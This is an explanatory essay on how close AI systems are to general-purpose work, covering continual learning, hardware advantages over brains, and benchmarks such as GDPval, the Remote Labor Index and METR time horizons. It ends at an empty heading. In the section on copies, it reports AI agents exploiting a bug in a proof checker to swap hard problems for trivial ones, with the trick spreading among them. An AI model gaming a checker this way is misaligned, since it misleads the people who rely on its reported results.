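Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, and the player knows at once when a level is over. But an estimator learns over months which suppliers deliver late and which kinds of roof always cost more than expected. The final bill for a job may arrive half a year after the estimate. A model doing this work would have to remember the right details until then and combine them with lessons from other jobs without losing what it already knew. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI score reflects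 its weakness at this kind of learning.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the problem with the formula

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the notes and procedures stored outside the model, and e for new experience. U is the update method, and n counts the updates. A system can learn by changing its weights, its notes and procedures, or both.

Changing the weights tends to damage older knowledge, because the same connections store many things. Researchers have known about this since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small language models 20 invented facts one at a time, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. When the training repeated a single statement of each fact, the model by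 the end answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. A model given the fact along with the question got 91%, though under more lenient marking.

How the model had learned an old fact made little difference to whether it still remembered that fact after later training. In a separate run with ten later facts, models kept 44% to 48% of the old knowledge if the later training was varied and only 8% to 9% if it was repetitive. So if a firm wants its model to remember last year's prices, varied training on this year's prices may matter more than extra training on last year's.

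Rehearsing old material alongside the new also helps. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model that did this kept 84.8% of its first task after five more updates, compared with 19.3% without rehearsal. The updates still harmed its general abilities, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. Updating weights also poses a commercial problem, because a developer that serves one model to thousands of firms can't write each firm's prices into the shared weights. Every firm would need its own version.

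Most agents therefore learn by keeping notes. *Continual Learning Exam* tests this with 120 series of five linked work assignments in fields such as finance, law and engineering. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next and can reuse what it saved earlier. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

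Those figures make the agents look worse than they are, because an agent that fails one assignment forfeits the rest of the series. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of all series, which is close to the actual result. The totals also don't separate failures caused by poor learning from ordinary mistakes on hard work. Even so, a firm would hesitate to rely on an estimator that got one job in four wrong.

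Notes can also cause errors. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies how a lesson from one kind of programming task can end up in the instructions for another. An estimating agent might similarly note that terraced houses need an extra 15% for difficult access, then add 15% to the estimate for a detached house with a wide drive. But *Learning on the Job* (2026) finds that agents with fixed weights can learn from feedback that arises in ordinary work. The building firm already produces plenty of this feedback, because the owner corrects estimates and every job ends with a bill.

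### Russell's doubts in 2022

In 2022, Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce general-purpose AI, because language systems trained on so much text still had a brittle and "often parrot-like" understanding. Russell also thought AI still needed a breakthrough in using accumulated knowledge to learn more.

Russell also expected researchers to return within a decade to systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly handling raw images and sound, though he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. Deep learning needed too much data and often failed in unfamiliar conditions, which might cause major projects such as self-driving cars to fail. Engineers can inspect a system that reasons from explicit knowledge, and they can improve it by adding a fact instead of collecting thousands of examples. Russell argued that neural networks are poor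 at expressing general knowledge, and that a learner needs prior knowledge to learn much from a few examples.

Recent mathematical proofs are evidence against the charge that AI systems only parrot their training data, because the proofs could not have been copied from it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal notes that, also in 2026, OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move when an outside force acts on them. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

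Russell's doubt about data and computing power holds up better, because the systems behind these results also depend on reinforcement learning and on long reasoning when they are used. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in 2026 that without such reasoning, the newest models still did poorly even on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Some of the breakthroughs Russell asked for have arrived, but they came from within deep learning.

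Neural networks now write formal rules themselves, which brings logic back in a form Russell did not quite predict. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13% to 95% without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra invented its own algebraic shorthand for the games. This fits Russell's remark that a system can learn such structured knowledge from data rather than get it from engineers.

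Logic without neural networks has done less well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic system that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for only $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the competition in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, far below the 2026 winner's 91.25%.

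The doubt about using accumulated knowledge remains because agents still struggle to learn on the job. In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation also argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly. The autumn's results on unfamiliar games weaken the first condition, but the second still stands, because a game level is either finished or not and a computer can check a proof line by line. The foundation says GPT-6 Astra is not AGI, partly because the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

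An estimate can't be checked that way. If a job costs 20% more than the estimate, the cause might be a careless count of the bricks, three weeks of rain, or a customer who changed the windows halfway through. Someone who watched the job can often identify the cause, but a model given only the two totals would have no way to determine what to learn from them.

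## Speed, memory, bandwidth and copying: what computers have over brains

Russell expects that if researchers solve those problems and one system can learn any job at least as readily as a person, its hardware will put it far ahead of people in many areas from the start.

Others had made similar arguments earlier. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what a mind would gain by running on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten such advantages in a 2014 book, and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, listed six: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, moving between machines, exact copying, and sharing experience between copies. ASI, or artificial superintelligence,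 is AI that outdoes large groups of experts at virtually everything. All six advantages grow as computers improve, while brains stay much the same.

The advantages are real, but some of the figures people quote for them are misleading.

### Speed

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Bostrom points out that anything a person does in under a second can therefore take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once. That works well for recognising a face, but badly for working out a loan balance month by month over 25 years, because each figure depends on the one before.

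However, the factor of ten million compares one neuron with one processor, and a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what the whole brain does. One method is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

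Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match a human brain. In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could together reach that speed. But scaling up from software that imitates the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, gives figures from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the software. Estimates this uncertain can't show that computers have more total processing power than a brain. Even if computers do, Carlsmith warns that the right software might be very hard to create.

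A more useful comparison for office work is how fast people and models produce text. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 68.2 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a smaller model. The table assumes that a token is about three quarters of an English word.

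| | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Expert typist | 120 |
| Comfortable speed for a spoken presentation | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 7,700 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 45,000 |

So the machine is roughly 25 to 375 times faster than the typist, far less than ten million times. A large model does billions of operations for every token, and Genewein and colleagues note that chips can spend more time moving data to and from memory than calculating. But a computer can work all 168 hours of the week, while an office manager works about 40, which multiplies the computer's advantage by another four.

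Speed also costs money. Willison (2026) reports that the fast mode cost six times the normal price for only 2.5 times the speed. Codex-Spark was faster still, but partly because it was a smaller and less capable model. These premiums may not matter for long, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the price of fast mode would fall to the original price of normal mode within about 16 months.

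### More computing and better answers

A faster computer doesn't help much if the program uses a poor method. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) accounted for a factor of about 43,000.

Letting a model think for longer improves its answers, but Genewein and colleagues report that current models plateau fairly soon. An estimating program that has never learned how clay soil moves will probably not work it out by going over the drawings another thousand times. The Go programs that lost to an average player also calculated far more than their opponent did.

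### Bandwidth

Computers communicate far faster than people, according to Lawrence's *Living Together* (2017). A person talking or reading manages at most about 60 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. Computers communicate at gigabits per second, and even one gigabit per second is about 17 million times as fast.

Estimates of the human rate vary, mostly because researchers disagree about how much information a word contains. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assume one bit per letter, since English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. On that assumption, a typist who types ten letters a second produces 10 bits per second. They find similar rates in other activities, including playing Tetris and memorising a Rubik's cube. The lecture notes *The AI Moment*, which build on Lawrence's work, assume 12 bits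 per word. At 160 words a minute, that is 32 bits per second, or 1,920 bits a minute, close to the 2,000 that Lawrence (2026) now gives.

The computer's figure of a gigabit per second includes every bit that passes down the cable, needed or not, while the human figure includes only the choices that affect the task. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, so a person takes in about as much as a computer when both are measured the same way.

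The human figure also leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, in low-level control of the muscles and in the surroundings. A bricklayer may need only a few bits to decide where to put the next brick, but their hands constantly adjust to the brick's weight and the mortar's wetness.

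Reading speed is a fairer comparison. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's language models can take in several books in seconds. If that means three 80,000-word books in ten seconds, the model is nearly 6,000 times faster than a person reading 250 words a minute, who would need 16 hours.

Over a lifetime this adds up. Someone who read for eight hours every day for 50 years would reach

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words

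A person who read all day for a lifetime would read about 2.2 billion words, and hardly anyone has come close. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years will read 7,280 books, or about 580 million words if each has 80,000. The paper's most extreme example is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000 books, which would be about 1.8 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. A person reading all day would need about 5,000 lifetimes to read that much.

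This speed matters most when the answer is somewhere in more material than anyone has time to read. Suppose the building firm wants to know how the town has treated extensions like its own. The archive holds 20,000 decisions of 1,000 words each, which the office manager would need 33 working weeks to read and the model about a quarter of an hour. Russell gives a larger example, in which computers examine satellite images of every object on Earth bigger than 50 centimetres, every day, when the weather allows.

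### Memory

People can keep only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, according to an estimate Bostrom uses, but chunks get larger with expertise. A beginner has to remember the inner wall, the outer wall, the gap and the insulation separately, while an experienced builder can remember all four as one chunk, a "cavity wall".

Nobody knows how much a brain can store over a lifetime. Bostrom cites an estimate of one billion bits, less than a cheap phone holds. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound of about 60 terabytes (10¹⁴ synapses with about five bits each), which would fit on a few large hard disks.

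A computer can store a document but fail to recall it when it is needed. A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context, the text it is processing. This can be as long as several books, far more than a person can keep in mind, but it has a fixed limit. The town's archive would be too long, so the model would have to read it in batches and keep notes, or search for particular words. If it searches for "well" but the 1962 record uses "disused shaft", it may miss the one decision that matters. A model also may not be able to use everything in a long context. GPT-5 could process very long documents but earned only four of the ten points for working memory on the AGI score.

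A machine's memory is therefore most useful when the task requires exact details and someone has already gathered the right documents. A model can check every clause of a 300-page contract against every other clause, while a lawyer has to rely on knowing which clauses usually conflict. The model is less useful for deciding what to remember from six months on a building site.

### Copies

A person needs two or three decades to grow up and train for skilled work. Sotala cites an American estimate that raising a child to age 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000. After training a model, a developer can copy the file to make a second one that starts with everything the first has learned. The only further cost is the hardware to run the copy.

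A workforce of copies could therefore grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite research finding that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects that hundreds of millions of "digital minds" could exist by the early 2030s, and doubts that a shortage of chips will limit their number. Shiller counts systems with traits such as lasting goals and a stable personality, and in the median case expects most of them to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and the like, so the estimate isn't a forecast of how many workers AI could replace. Its uncertainty also spans several orders of magnitude.

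Copies could also share what they learn. Bostrom imagined a billion of them synchronising their memories every hour. If one copy learned that a supplier's bricks cracked in frost, every building firm using the system could know within hours. At present, agents mostly have to share what they learn through notes rather than retraining.

Even a complete record of one copy's work may not be enough for another copy to learn from, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Suppose one copy added 15% to an estimate after a phone call about a blocked road. If the record contains the estimate but not the call, another copy might learn to add 15% without learning when to.

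Another problem is that copies make the same mistakes. If five builders independently inspect a plot and each has a 20% chance of overlooking an old well, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. Five copies of one program looking at the same photographs may all miss it, so the chance could stay close to 20%. A firm that wants a second opinion would do better to ask a different model or a person.

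Bad habits can spread between agents as quickly as useful knowledge. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof-checking program let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating.

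### A project with thinking a hundred times faster

A building extension might take 50 weeks, with 30 weeks of design, pricing and planning followed by 20 weeks of construction. If a computer does the thinking 100 times faster, the first 30 weeks shrink to about two days. Construction still takes 20 weeks, so the whole project takes 20.3 weeks and is only about 2.5 times faster.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for machines with many processors and Sotala applies to digital minds:

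speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and n is how many times faster that part becomes. For the extension, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/100), or 2.46. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise the speedup only to 2.5.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster |
|---|---|
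| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

A mathematical proof is near the bottom of this table, and most work with materials or people is higher up. A builder has to wait for mortar to set, for deliveries to arrive, and for the customer to choose the tiles, which may take a week. Science has similar delays. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but testing them will still take as long as the chemical reaction or the growth of the organism.

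Amdahl's law assumes that faster thinking leaves the rest of the project unchanged, which is too pessimistic. Much of the benefit may come from using the extra speed to do more thinking. The firm could compare thousands of ways to schedule the work and have more of the parts made in advance. If that cut the building time to ten weeks, the whole project would take 10.3 weeks, nearly five times faster than before. Similarly, a scientist with better hypotheses needs fewer experiments.

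### Is a narrow channel an advantage?

Lawrence's deeper objection is that communicating slowly may be part of what makes people intelligent. The argument starts from the "embodiment factor", which is computing power divided by the rate of communication. Lawrence estimates that a desktop computer performs 10¹⁰ operations per second and communicates 10⁹ bits per second, a ratio of 10. For a person the figures are 10¹⁸ and 100, a ratio of 10¹⁶. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power would reduce that to 10¹³, but people would still compute vastly more than they can express.

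According to Lawrence, people therefore have to choose carefully what to communicate. Each person keeps a mental model of the world and of the other people in it. When a builder tells an electrician "same as the Harris job", those five words stand for a whole wiring plan, because both remember the job and each knows that the other does. A computer could send the plan itself. Because it has no need to economise, it may never develop the concepts that make such short messages possible.

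Genewein and colleagues take this seriously and discuss a related worry, that AI systems learn their concepts from people and may be unable to form new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as models use today, but limiting the scientific knowledge in it to what people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

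The main reply is that language models seem to have acquired human abstractions by training on human writing. *The AI Moment* accepts much of this. It calls such models "human analogue machines" and explains that they developed something like the concepts people use to describe the world because they had to reproduce human literature and art. Such concepts are enough for most jobs, including building, since people have already worked them out and written them down.

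Whether machines can form new concepts is harder to settle, but limited storage, like slow communication, encourages abstraction. A model's weights are too small to hold its training text word for word, so it has to find patterns that summarise the text. There is also some evidence of invention, such as GPT-6 Astra's algebraic shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Lawrence may well be right that narrow channels are valuable, but engineers can build them into machines, and the notes-only version of ARC-AGI-3 is one example.

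### Where the advantages decide the outcome

Russell's claim is convincing as a claim about "many areas". The advantages are decisive when a system already has the skill, the material is digital and a computer can check the result at once. Genewein and colleagues mention AI agents that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Copies can divide work like this into pieces and test each piece separately. In the building firm, a system with these advantages would be far better than the office manager at searching the archive, and it could reprice the whole job whenever the customer moved a window.

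These advantages make much less difference to bricklaying. A faster processor doesn't make a robot's arm move faster, and copying a program that can't lay bricks doesn't give it that ability. Meetings with a client also go at the client's pace, since the client can follow only about 160 words a minute however quickly the system produces them.

Many tasks fall in between. To decide how deep the foundations should be on a sloping plot, a system could read every soil survey in the county and compare the plot with thousands of others. This might show exactly where the risk lay, but someone would still have to dig a hole to check the soil.

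## How much paid work current systems can do

Researchers can also answer part of the question by giving AI systems work that people are paid to do, then having people in the same trade judge the results. The three best-known tests of this kind give very different answers. In one, leading systems beat professionals more often than they lose. In another, the system with the best score published by July 2026 failed about five projects out of six. The third measures how long a task can get before a system fails half the time.

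### Office tasks with everything supplied

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quotation for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, an expert in the occupation compared the system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

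When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). It won 60% outright and tied 14%. A model only as good as the professionals would have won 43% with the same share of ties, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well ahead of them on these tasks.

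Newer models are probably further ahead, but it is hard to know by how much. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which has entries up to November 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in first place, compares models only with one another, not with people.

Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Some experts could probably also guess which work came from a machine, because Grok's output occasionally identified it by name.

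A bigger limitation is that each task comes with everything needed to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the six-person building firm, pricing an extension from finished drawings and a price list would make a good GDPval task, but finding out that the client will cancel the job if the old apple tree has to be removed would not.

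### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost the clients about $600 each. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would think its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

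At the launch in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 managed it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic has released stronger models since.

In one project, the client supplied a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 did better than the other two models in the comparison, but no client would have accepted its work as finished. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

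Evaluators had to open the 3D file to catch that, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI judges are useful for comparing models but not for determining whether any of them is good enough.

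Failed attempts also raise the cost of each acceptable project. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the freelancer charged, and someone would still have to check which projects were acceptable.

### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, a leading model at the time, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

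| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week | – |

The figures for the 2025 models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks than the original paper. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the result for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the old pace.

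To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points give a b of about 0.8. If the same curve held all the way down, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

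That last figure is probably too pessimistic. METR (2026) found that its curve tends to fall too gently, and that reasonable alternatives would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A business that needs dependable work should still expect it only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

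The horizons for the newest models are also the least certain. In the January 2026 version of the test, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The November update added longer tasks.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also does not always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens comparisons with the early years of the trend more than comparisons between recent years, because leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

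METR measures horizons on tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do any job for a week. The people whose times METR uses are also new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or an outside contractor, who would need longer than someone already familiar with the project.

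### Why the answers differ

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but matched the freelancer's work on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Differences in scoring explain some of the gap. On GDPval, an expert picks the better of two documents, and a neat layout may influence the choice. On the Index, the evaluator judges the work as a client would, and one serious fault, such as a missing 3D model, can make the whole project unacceptable. But both tests compare the machine's work with a professional's and give credit for a tie, so scoring alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 71% and 2.5%.

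The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer, so length probably does not explain the difference, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, and finished in minutes some programming jobs that take people a long time.

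The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files. Brand and Burnham explain that the Index is weighted heavily towards video, design and 3D modelling because its projects had to produce results that evaluators could look at or listen to. An agent has to operate drawing and editing programs and then spot mistakes in the picture, which AI models have always been worse at than working with text.

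METR's measure differs from both because a model can check programming work as it goes. If a program crashes, the model gets an error message and can try again, whereas a crooked bathroom wall produces no such message. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that computers could score all of METR's original tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind.

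### Right once and right every time

Average scores also don't show how consistently a system performs. A firm that prices 40 extensions a year needs to know whether a system that did well on one will do well on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

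The exam has 136 groups of four very similar questions, 544 in all. The researchers calculated the usual score for a single try and also how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
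|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, so it got all 16 tries right much more often than the 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶) expected if its mistakes had been scattered at random. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking again won't help with those, but a firm can learn which they are and give them to a person. Similarly, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its time horizon, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

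About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More thinking hardly helped with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. This weakness fits the low scores on the freelance projects. It would also be a problem for a builder, because a program that counts 11 windows in a drawing that shows 12 will order the wrong number, even if its arithmetic is correct.

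The exam is harder than everyday use in some ways. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they didn't allow tools, so a model could not enlarge part of a picture or write a program to count things. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of questions correctly. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all four in a group right only 68% of the time with one attempt at each. The best models are probably more consistent than people on this exam overall, but they make mistakes where a person would not think to check.

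### Why physical work is harder

Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models tended to do badly on opposite kinds of question. In the larger set of questions they gave people, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

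The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. Computers could already do well at draughts and intelligence tests, but engineers found it extremely hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not especially good at it.

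A second reason, new with modern AI, is a shortage of data. The internet contains trillions of words for a language model to learn from, but very few recordings of how hard a bricklayer's fingers press on a brick.

Robot developers get around part of this shortage by taking a model already trained on pictures and text and training it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The resulting vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and predicts the robot's next movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. To teach robots to walk, developers often use reinforcement learning in a simulator, where thousands of virtual robots can fall without damaging any hardware.

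Early results showed that knowledge from the internet carries over to robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind tested its RT-2 model on objects, backgrounds and instructions that had not appeared in the robot's training. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot data.

Robots also improve with practice on the job. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described a model, π*0.6, that learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour. Robots running the model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption and assembled packaging boxes in a factory. Amazon said in 2025 that its warehouse robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the kinds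 of item in stock.

Robots have had time to improve since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum. They also cover only single tasks that the developers had chosen and trained for. A bathroom installation might have 20 steps, and a robot that completes each one 98% of the time would get through all 20 without a mistake only 67% of the time. A mistake in this work can also do far more damage than dropping a towel, since a badly sealed pipe can ruin the ceiling below. Electricians also work inside old walls, which vary from builder to builder and are far less predictable than a warehouse.

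### How much work happens at a computer

If software is well ahead of robots, it matters how much paid work requires no physical labor. In 2020, when the pandemic had closed many workplaces, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated something closely related, the share of jobs that people could do entirely from home. Using surveys from the O*NET database, they ruled out occupations whose workers typically had to do things like work outdoors or operate vehicles or machinery. They concluded that 37% of American jobs could be done from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages.

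This figure is too high as an estimate of computer work, because some of those jobs are mostly talking to people. A teacher can give a lesson over video, but most of the work is still interacting with the children.

GDPval's method gives a second estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model label every task in an occupation as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted the occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work was. Workers in the 44 occupations they picked earn $3 trillion a year, which is 29% of the roughly $10.5 trillion American employers pay in wages (about 154 million employees at an average of $68,000). If only the minimum 60% of the work in these occupations is digital, digital work's share of wages is 17%.

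That calculation leaves out smaller digital occupations and the paperwork in other jobs. But the 44 occupations include registered nurses, whose most important work is at the bedside, so the labels seem too broad. The true figure could be anywhere from a sixth to nearly a half of wages, and a third is a reasonable guess. In the building firm, the owner and the office manager together also account for a third of the pay if all six people earn the same, although both do some work away from their desks.

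Multiplying that third by a test score gives an unreliable estimate of how much paid work AI can do, because neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index is a random sample of computer work. The result also depends heavily on the test. GDPval's 74% would imply that AI can do work worth 25% of American wages, while the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% would imply 5%. Both calculations also assume that firms could buy parts of a job separately. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Anthropic's latest model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most actual jobs.

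### Judgment, other people and unfamiliar trades

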